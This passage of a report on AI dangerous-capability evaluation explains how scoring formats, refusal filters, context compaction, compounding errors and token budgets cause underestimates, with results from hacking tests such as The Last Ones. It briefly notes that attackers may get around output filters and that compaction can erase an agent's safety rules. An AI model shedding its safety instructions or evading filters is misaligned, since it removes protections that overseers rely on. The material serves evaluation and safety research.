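GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44% in chemistry, which corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%, which corresponds to about 73%. Even these estimates may be too high, because a model that can rule out two bad options will guess correctly half the time. Jin and colleagues correct their ability estimates for random guessing, but this cannot remove the advantage of recognising an answer the model could not have produced.

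Multiple-choice questions can also be too easy to reveal differences between models. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and GPT-4o both scored 98.7% on 75 cybersecurity questions. This result is not enough to conclude that the two are equally good at hacking.

*Multi-select* questions, which require the model to mark all the true statements in a list and no false ones, tend to understate what a model knows. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. At 80% per statement the score is 33%, and with pure guessing it is about 3%. This format almost eliminates lucky guesses, but a model with useful partial knowledge can look weak. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also reporting accuracy on each statement.

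Real attackers do not start with a list that contains the right answer, so open-ended questions are usually closer to what they need than multiple-choice questions. But an attacker choosing between two plans could show both to a model, which would then only have to recognise the better one. Neither format tests laboratory work, which researchers study in trials where people carry out the work themselves.

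Free-form answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers. Jin and colleagues used an AI judge to rate how usable harmful replies were on a 100-point scale, and three experts rated 50 of the same replies. The judge's scores were 18.4 points higher on average, and its ranking of the replies matched the experts' only moderately (a correlation of 0.63). Switching from multiple choice to free-form answers can therefore remove one source of inflated scores, the format, and introduce another, the judge.

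### Right answers that a program cannot read

Automatic marking usually requires answers in a strict format, such as a single letter or a fixed line at the end. A model can reach the right answer but break the format. Llama 4 often reasons in writing and mentions several options before it answers. When Gringras had the marking program take the last answer in each reply instead of an earlier one, the model's accuracy on the bias questions rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.

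Another program searched for any capital letter standing alone, so it recorded the pronoun "I" as the answer in replies that began "I can determine that...". This hardly affected the score of a software framework that elicited one-letter replies, but it sharply lowered the score of one that elicited longer replies. Fixing the error reduced the gap between their scores from 48 points to 15. Gringras found the error only by reading the replies alongside their scores.

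Length limits can have the same effect. When Gemini 3 Pro answered multiple-choice questions through an online service that cut replies off at 1,024 tokens, 3.0% of its replies were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through two other services. A larger dispute concerns puzzles whose full solutions may have been too long for the models to write out.

How evaluators count unreadable replies can change a conclusion. With map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice replies were unreadable. Gringras found that its safety score fell by 14.7 points with those replies counted as unsafe and by 10.7 with them left out. For Gemini 3 Pro with tools, leaving out unreadable replies turned a fall of 1.6 points into a rise of 0.6. Counting an unreadable reply as a failure is cautious in a safety test, because it makes the model look worse, but in a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look less dangerous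 than it may be.

### Refusals and empty replies

In their knowledge test, Jin and colleagues give zero marks to wrong answers, empty replies and replies that the scoring program cannot read, which can hide why a model failed. In their separate test of 200 open-ended requests, Claude Opus 4.5 gave no usable content in 23% of cases. It refused in words in only 3.5% and returned an empty reply in the other 19.5%. They attribute the empty replies mainly to a filter between the model and the user. A provider can switch off such a filter for some customers, and an attacker may get around it.

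In a possible example from the knowledge scores, Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than the older Opus 4.5 in biology (78.4% against 84.7%) but higher in chemistry. The newer model may know less biology, or a filter may have blocked more of its replies.

Methods for detecting refusals make mistakes. Jin and colleagues search the first 500 characters of a reply for set phrases, so a reply that opens with an apology and then supplies the information counts as a refusal. Gringras compared a keyword method with an AI judge on 11,622 replies and found weak agreement. The score was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Relying on keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

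A better record counts correct answers, wrong answers, refusals, empty replies and unreadable replies separately. Suppose that out of 100 questions a model gets 60 right and 20 wrong, refuses 12, returns nothing for 5 and gives unreadable replies to 3. The usual score is 60%. The model got 75% of the 80 questions with readable answers right, but that figure may mislead because refusals probably cluster on the most dangerous questions. If it also knew the answers to the 20 questions it refused or didn't answer readably, its true score would be 80%, so the results support only a range from 60% to 80%.

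Evaluators can narrow that range by checking the 3 unreadable replies by hand, resending, with the filter off, the 5 questions that got empty replies, and asking a helpful-only version of the model the 12 refused questions.

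## Memory: keeping track over many steps

Breaking into a company's network can take hundreds of steps, and an attacker at step 200 may need something learned at step 20. A model can have every skill the task requires and still fail because it no longer has information from an earlier step.

### Where a model keeps information

At each step, a language model can normally use only what it learned in training and the text it receives, so the scaffold resends the task history every time. The context window limits how much of that history fits. Models also use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near either end.

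*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A *long-horizon* task needs many steps, a *long-context* model can take in a lot of text at once, and a system with *long-term memory* keeps information from one step or session to another. A model with a huge context window may still keep nothing between sessions, and a scaffold that keeps good notes can let a model with a small window work through a long task.

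*External memory* is a store outside the context window, such as a text file or searchable database, that the agent writes to and reads from later. It can hold far more than the window, but the agent has to find the right note, and the note may be out of date. Chen and colleagues cite a test that included facts revised over time. Seven systems, some with external memory and some without, averaged 27.9% accuracy on it.

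### Context compaction

*Context compaction* replaces the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary, so the model can keep working after its context window would have filled up. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical procedure. When the space left in the window falls below a threshold, the model writes a summary of its work so far. It then resumes with the summary and the last few turns, which are kept word for word. On a long task this happens repeatedly, and each new summary builds on the previous one.

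*Slipstream* (2026) reports that agents now routinely compact their context well before the window is full. They then treat the summary as if it were the full record. The model writes the summary before it is clear which details will matter, so it may leave out a file name that the agent later needs. *Memex(RL)* (2026) proposes keeping a short index in the context window and the full records in an external store, where the agent can look them up.

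A fault in compaction can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability. *T1* (2026), a study of training agents to work at a command line, describes a run in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because the requested summary length did not match the space available. The agents continued with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more task attempts hit their time limits. The run kept producing scores, so someone who looked only at those could have blamed the model.

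*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) argues that agents lose their place in a task as well as losing facts. It compares an agent's next actions at the same point in a task when the agent has the full history, a summary, or only the most recent text. The experiments could not fully separate the effects of information the summary left out, progress it misreported, and information the agent had but did not use.

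Compaction may also remove instructions that were keeping a score low by making the model cautious. Chen and colleagues describe research in which compaction erased the safety rules an agent had received at the start. In a long dangerous-capability test, a model could lose both such instructions and the facts it needs.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error. It then completes t steps in a row with probability pᵗ. The length H that it can complete with success rate s is:

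H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | about 2 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps | about 22 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps | about 223 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps | about 2,231 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change a model's score on a test of single steps, but it would let the model complete tasks ten times as long. On a 500-step task, the success rate would rise from 0.7% to 61%. An evaluator who gave a model with 99% per-step accuracy 20 attempts at that task would probably see no successes.

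Self-correction changes these figures. If a model repairs a share r of its errors without using extra steps, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). A model with 99% accuracy that repairs nine out of ten errors can therefore complete as many steps as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. Models often do much worse when they have to find their mistakes unaided. In one comparison of three models, cited by Chen and colleagues, the strongest corrected only 16.7% of its own errors, a rate that would extend 69 steps to about 83.

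Outside feedback makes mistakes easier to fix. A hacking agent often gets an error message when a command fails, and can try again. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as an action that alerts the defenders.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Chen and colleagues call this a useful starting assumption, but not a confirmed law. They point to Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which one error led to another and the model rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

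### Execution without planning

A long task usually tests planning and knowledge as well as execution, the ability to carry out a plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution by giving models the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word as its plan, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total.

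The researchers first tested open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge.

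Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues tested two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the influence of the models' own earlier mistakes, which they call *self-conditioning*. They rewrote the record of previous answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with a perfect record, which shows an effect of length, and it fell further as they added errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

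*Thinking models*, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, did not show this self-conditioning effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate on turn 100 whether all their previous answers were right or all were wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The scaffold also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped. Deleting the history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

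Sinha and colleagues then put many words into a single turn and measured how many each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the formula in reverse, assuming a constant error rate.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

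A single-step test could hardly distinguish these models. However, the exercise is simpler than any real attack, and a model could add the numbers in groups instead of in order. Success on it is necessary for long tasks but does not show that a model can complete them. All four models are from 2025, and newer ones handle much longer tasks.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A simple rule determines each move, so adding disks mainly makes the solution longer.

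*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that thinking models fail on larger versions of this puzzle. The team asked models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to write out every move, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. For most models, accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine disks. Close to that point, the models also began to reason less, leaving most of their token budget unused. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference. The team concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

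Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was at fault. Some models had written that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen also noticed that Apple had marked models as failing on impossible versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. Under its rules, six or more pairs of people cannot cross in a boat that holds three.

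Claude Opus wrote most of the comment. The first version contained a serious error, which came from a human reader's suggestion. The error was to assume that models rewrote the whole list of moves at each step of their reasoning, which would have exhausted the 64,000 tokens at about seven disks. In practice they wrote the list once, at about 10 tokens per move. Eight disks need roughly 2,600 tokens and 12 need 41,000, so the limit starts to matter only at 12 or 13 disks. In the revised comment, Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before this point, and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

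Shojaee and colleagues at Apple responded with a revised paper that dropped the impossible puzzles and all tests with more than 12 disks, but showed that the first wrong move usually came early. It came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of about 1,000 moves with ten. Running out of space or stopping early can't explain errors at that point. The team rejected asking models to write a program instead, because the standard solutions are probably in the training data and writing one would not test whether a model can follow the steps itself.

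An early error rules out the token limit as the cause, but it does not show that the reasoning failed. It could also come from a constant error rate per move. If a model got 2.5% of moves wrong, its first error would come at move 40 on average, and it would complete 255 moves only about 0.2% of the time. However, a constant error rate does not explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. At 2.5%, it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 46% of the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time. It also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 correct moves with ten.

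Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula that allows for nearly perfect scores on short tasks followed by a steep fall. They suggest that small errors build up in *attention*, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of a text, and that the model goes wrong only when their total passes a threshold. In a simple case of the formula, with task length c and a noise level r, accuracy is:

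accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

If r were 0.0001, for example, accuracy would be almost 100% at 31 moves, 14% at 255 and 1% at 1,023. To test the full formula on the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions would not work, and told the models exactly how to find each move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. The formula also fitted most results on seven other kinds of task, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model use a fixed method. A good fit is evidence for accumulating errors, though other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

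### A few moves at a time

If long answers caused the collapse, shorter ones should prevent it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, though it struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. Apple's failures with six or more pairs came from unsolvable versions, so they are not evidence about the models' ability.

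Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had models solve the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. A tool blocked illegal moves and showed the new position, so the models did not have to remember where the disks were. The performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 still collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often moved in loops. The results come from single runs, and the interactive test did not use the thinking versions of these models. The prompt also contained every previous move, so self-conditioning may have contributed.

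*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) removed the history as well. Each request contained the solution method and the current position, and asked for a single move. With up to 12 disks, the thinking model o4-mini was wrong no more than 8% of the time at any step. Most of its errors were in choosing the move, even though it had the method. Such errors are easy to correct by asking the model several times and counting its answers as votes. If a model is wrong 8% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, accepting an answer only when it leads by three votes reduces the error rate to about 0.07%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used single-step requests and voting to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves.

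Voting fails on steps that a model usually gets wrong. In Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. It often chose the right move but dropped a piece when copying out a long row of identical letters. They suggest numbering the pieces, which might remove this difficulty without changing the puzzle. They instead had the model predict eight moves ahead from overlapping starting points and combined the predictions by vote. With 13 pieces on each side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%.

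These experiments suggest that output limits explain little of the collapse at eight disks, though they would have mattered on the largest puzzles. Errors in carrying out a known method explain much more, because models failed even when given the method, and the same kind of model completed a million moves when a scaffold isolated and checked each step. It remains unclear why Gemini failed in short stretches, or why models that could see the disks went round in loops. Gemini had to work out the method for itself, so some of its failures may reflect weak planning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and attributes collapse on such puzzles to limits on how much of a changing situation a model can track.

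Apple's ban on programs made sense for a study of unaided reasoning. The same ban would usually cause false negatives in a dangerous-capability test, because an attacker can let the model write and run code.

### What external memory adds

External memory can raise scores considerably. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5 mini on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model solved 39 of 50 tasks without external memory and between 47 and 49 with it. The memory held records of earlier tasks, so the gain probably includes learning from experience as well as better recall. When three quarters of the stored entries were irrelevant, the share of useful records among the top five retrieved fell from 20.2% to 12.4% in an unlimited memory but hardly changed in one that discarded its least useful entries.

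An agent's performance also depends on the kind of memory it has. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) describes an agent with two layers of memory, a workspace and a global store. The researchers switched off one layer at a time and kept the models and budgets the same. The agent did best with both layers, and the workspace alone was more useful than the global store alone. Removing either layer also increased the number of tokens the agent used to store and retrieve information.

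A badly designed memory aid can lower an agent's score. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model keeps a record of facts and unfinished goals and decides when to remind the agent of them. When the second model gave advice without keeping this record, the agent did better on telecoms tasks but worse on airline tasks than it did with no help. Agents also need to use the facts they retrieve to choose the right action. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that the main memory tests instead ask questions about past conversations.

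A score on a long task therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold. Chen and colleagues argue that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete, since the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. But they also cite evidence that elaborate ways of dividing up a task can make results worse, and they found no controlled comparison that shows how much of the ability comes from the model. A developer cannot assume that a model that fails in today's scaffold will still fail in next year's, even if nobody retrains it.

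Most attackers could give an agent a file for its notes, so a test that withholds one is likely to understate the danger. Evaluators who write the notes themselves risk overstating it if they list what to try next, since working that out may be the hardest part of the attack. Listing the passwords found so far only saves the agent from having to remember them.

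## Limits on tokens, turns and time

Evaluators usually stop an attempt when it reaches a set number of tokens, turns or minutes, or a set cost. These caps keep tests affordable and results comparable. But an attempt that reaches its cap scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that could have finished with a higher cap may be recorded as unable to do the task.

For a long time, a bigger budget of tokens or turns made little difference to results on hacking tests, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. That changed with models released around November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular. The two organizations ran parts of their private test collections with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. Recent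 models made good use of 10 to 50 times the token budgets that evaluators typically allow.

The token counts are so large partly because the task history counts again each time the scaffold resends it. A model with a 100,000-token history uses up 10 million tokens in about 100 turns.

### Why the longest tasks run out first

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, compares the number of tokens a task needs with the time it would take a skilled person. It covers 78 of the institute's hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. For each task, the researchers took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. Even these attempts used more tokens on longer tasks, so inefficiency alone does not explain the higher token use.

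The number of tokens needed grew as a power of the time a person takes to do the task, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person 60 times as long therefore needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget allows a full attempt only at shorter tasks.

Individual tasks vary a good deal around this trend, which cannot include tasks that no agent solved. There are also clear exceptions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, finished all six of the institute's longest hacking tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Each task would take an expert more than eight hours.

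### Measuring success at every budget

The institute's fullest study is by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took all seven. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI took five new tests:

- TerminalBench, which sets jobs at a computer's command line
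- SWE-Bench Pro, which sets software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, which sets advanced mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which asks expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, which tests replies in difficult medical conversations

For hacking, the researchers reused earlier results from ten models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. They also reused results from five models on a long simulated attack called The Last Ones.

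In the new tests, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, used context compaction, and let models submit up to 999 answers. A separate AI model ended an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. In one, it was told only that its answer had been saved, while in the other it was told whether the answer was correct, or its partial score on HealthBench, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. The reused hacking results all came from attempts with correctness feedback.

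The researchers then drew a success curve for each model. Let sᵢ be the best score in attempt i, and κᵢ the number of tokens used when the attempt first reached it. The score of that attempt at budget t, and the average over N attempts, are:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = [S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)] ÷ N

On a pass-or-fail test, S(t) is the share of attempts that produced a correct answer within t tokens. S(t) never falls as t increases, because a later wrong answer does not cancel an earlier correct one.

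To judge whether a curve had levelled off, they measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀(2)

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below 1 was classed as a plateau. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61% at 10 million has a slope of 1 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 3.3, so its curve is still rising.

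FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so each model made 60 attempts in each condition, five per problem. A single late success adds 1.7 percentage points, which is enough for the whole curve to count as rising.

### Where larger budgets helped

The gains below are averaged across the six models and measured from the upper end of the budgets other evaluators typically use. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

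| Test | Upper end of typical budget | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks almost flat in the fourth column only because the tested budget was less than 1.5 times the typical one. All six models were still improving when they reached the cap. SWE-Bench Pro really was close to flat. Models varied widely around the HLE and FrontierMath averages.

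The institute's post reports a very different figure for software, a rise of about 25% in performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains starting from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of that rise had happened. The post also does not specify whether the 25% is a rise in percentage points or a relative increase, such as from 40% to 50%.

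The starting point matters because typical budgets for the same test vary widely. Published limits on SWE-Bench Pro run from 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 250 turns misses almost nothing that a larger budget would show, but one who stops at 50 may miss a lot. Readers often cannot tell which limit was used, because 42 of the 61 published sources the researchers checked gave no token limit.

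On HealthBench, every attempt without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and none used up its budget. The curve is flat because models stopped producing new answers, so it is weak evidence about what 10 million tokens of useful work would achieve. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. That fits HealthBench, where models had no tools, but models also had no tools on HLE and still improved.

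### Hacking tests and time horizons

All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. In the March study, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Under a 10 million token cap, evaluators would have counted those tasks as beyond the models' ability. Each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points, so steady gains required exponentially more tokens.

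Budgets also affect the *time horizon*, which measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AISI estimates that the leading models' horizon on its hacking tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

Lyptus Research also found that GPT-5.3 Codex did better on hacking tasks with a larger token budget. Its 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

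The 14-hour figure is rough. In the institute's earlier account of this collection, the longest task took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, with few timed human attempts at them. Mythos Preview's perfect record on those six within 2.5 million tokens is also hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at that budget. In May 2026, METR similarly warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR also checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

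A low token cap can make evaluators underestimate how fast capabilities are improving, as well as how capable models are. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one.

AISI deliberately kept the 2.5-million-token cap when it tracked progress over time. The cap let AISI compare new models with old ones, and without the cap success rates were so high that it could not calculate time horizons. These are good reasons to use a low cap for ranking models, but the capped results do not establish the most a model can do.

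### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to reach protected data. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain. With up to 100 million tokens, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts.

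No model completed the chain with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for the model that completes the chain in more than half of its attempts.

When budgets are tight, a count of completed steps is more informative than a pass or fail. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint UK-US assessment, found in July 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's developer planned to release it for download, which would let whoever runs it set the budget.

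The curves can also provide evidence that a model lacks a capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. More tokens in the same scaffold would probably not have raised its score. The newer version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but near the top, while the first version was still improving at 100 million tokens.

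High scores on this test overstate the danger to well-defended companies. The simulated network has no active defenders, the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers included an attack path that works.

### Why newer models gain more from larger budgets

Hu and Frank found that added task demands reduced weaker models' performance the most, but the institute found that larger token budgets tend to help newer models more. One recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and older models gained less.

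These findings are compatible because a model has to be capable enough to use a large budget. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail a long task however many tokens it gets. One that has the skills may only need time to apply them. A still better model may finish within the small budget, which leaves little to gain. Three hypothetical models attempting the same long task might look like this:

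| Model | Success with a small budget | Success with a large budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| Stronger | 10% | 60% | 50 |
| Strongest | 85% | 95% | 10 |

As models improve, the gain first grows and then shrinks. Hu and Frank chose problems simple enough for small models to show some ability, so they mostly saw the gain shrink. Long hacking tasks are hard enough that the gain is still mostly growing for current models.

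The task-by-task results support this account. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models could reach more tasks in all six sets they analysed and solved those tasks more reliably in five, but used fewer tokens in only four. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving new tasks or failing less often, and less of it from using fewer tokens.

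In the same data, newer models benefited less than older ones on all five new tests when the researchers divided a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, though the trend is weak because there were only six models. Progress is also uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

### Feedback and repeated answers

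Telling a model when its answer is correct gives it help that many real users would not have. Larger budgets raised scores even when models had to judge their own answers, by 8.3 points on HLE and 11.4 on FrontierMath. With feedback, the gain was much larger on HLE (15.5 points) but about the same on FrontierMath (11.9).

Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the threat model. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked. Someone designing a pathogen would have to run experiments to find out, so telling the model when its answers are correct in a biology test could badly overstate how much it would help.

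Allowing many answers is a more serious problem. Scores rose from the first answer to the best result by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on HLE. Even without feedback, the researchers gave full credit if any answer in an attempt was right, although a real user would have to know which one to trust. Counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most tests, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

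Allowing repeated answers can also let a model succeed by luck. A model with a 2% chance of guessing correctly on each try has a 33% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries. On a four-option question, a model that is told whether each answer is correct can always succeed by its fourth try by ruling out wrong options. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE for this reason.

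Scores also depend on whether the token budget is used for one attempt or split across several. Splitting it across ten attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average HLE score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and only when the total budget was close to 10 million tokens, because with smaller budgets each attempt was too short to get far.

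### What larger budgets cost

Attempts at 50 million tokens cost the institute about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. This is a real expense for evaluators who test many models, but $10 per attempt would not deter an attacker.

Irregular suggests measuring the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three budgets:

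| Cost per attempt | Successes out of ten | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $20.00 |
| $10 | 8 | $12.50 |
| $30 | 9 | $33.33 |

AISI and Irregular found in their data that the cost per success falls and then rises as the limit increases. An evaluator can sensibly save money by setting the limit where that cost is lowest, but this point is not the limit of the model's ability, and an attacker who needs only one success might be willing to pay more.

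Spending more does not always improve a model's results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that human experts became the cheaper choice at budgets between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, but this comparison matters little for an attacker who cannot hire such an expert.

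An evaluation run may cost more simply because the task is larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this reason from inference scaling. If a 20-hour job needs far more tokens than a one-hour job, giving the agent those tokens does not give it an unfair advantage.

### Choosing what to measure

A score from cheap runs is a useful measure of what someone with little money or time could get from the model. It becomes a false negative when people use it to judge what a well-funded attacker could get. A July 2026 note from METR describes several ways to summarise a curve of scores against spending, each suited to a different question.

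| Measure | Question it answers | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed cost | How well does the agent do for this much money? | The score would keep rising with more money |
| Score at the plateau | How well does it do once more money stops helping? | The curve never levels off |
| Cost of a fixed score | How cheaply can it reach this level? | The agent never reaches it |
| Return on extra spending | How much would more money add? | The curve has no regular shape |

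The resources a model needs to reach a fixed score are often the most direct measure of a dangerous ability, because a threat model can specify both the harmful result and the resources available to the attacker. But this measure can't be calculated for a model that has not yet reached that score, which is when evaluators most want a warning.

METR also points out that reading a curve off one long run differs from making separate runs with different budgets. An agent that knows it has only 1 million tokens may work differently from one that expects 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues took their success curves from long runs, so the curves may understate what a model could do with a small budget if it planned for one.

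### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Evaluators could save a lot of time if short runs predicted the results of long ones. Average scores look promising for this because they rise smoothly. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks on which agents work for 12 hours at a time, found that progress on individual tasks varied widely, but average scores followed a simple S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time.

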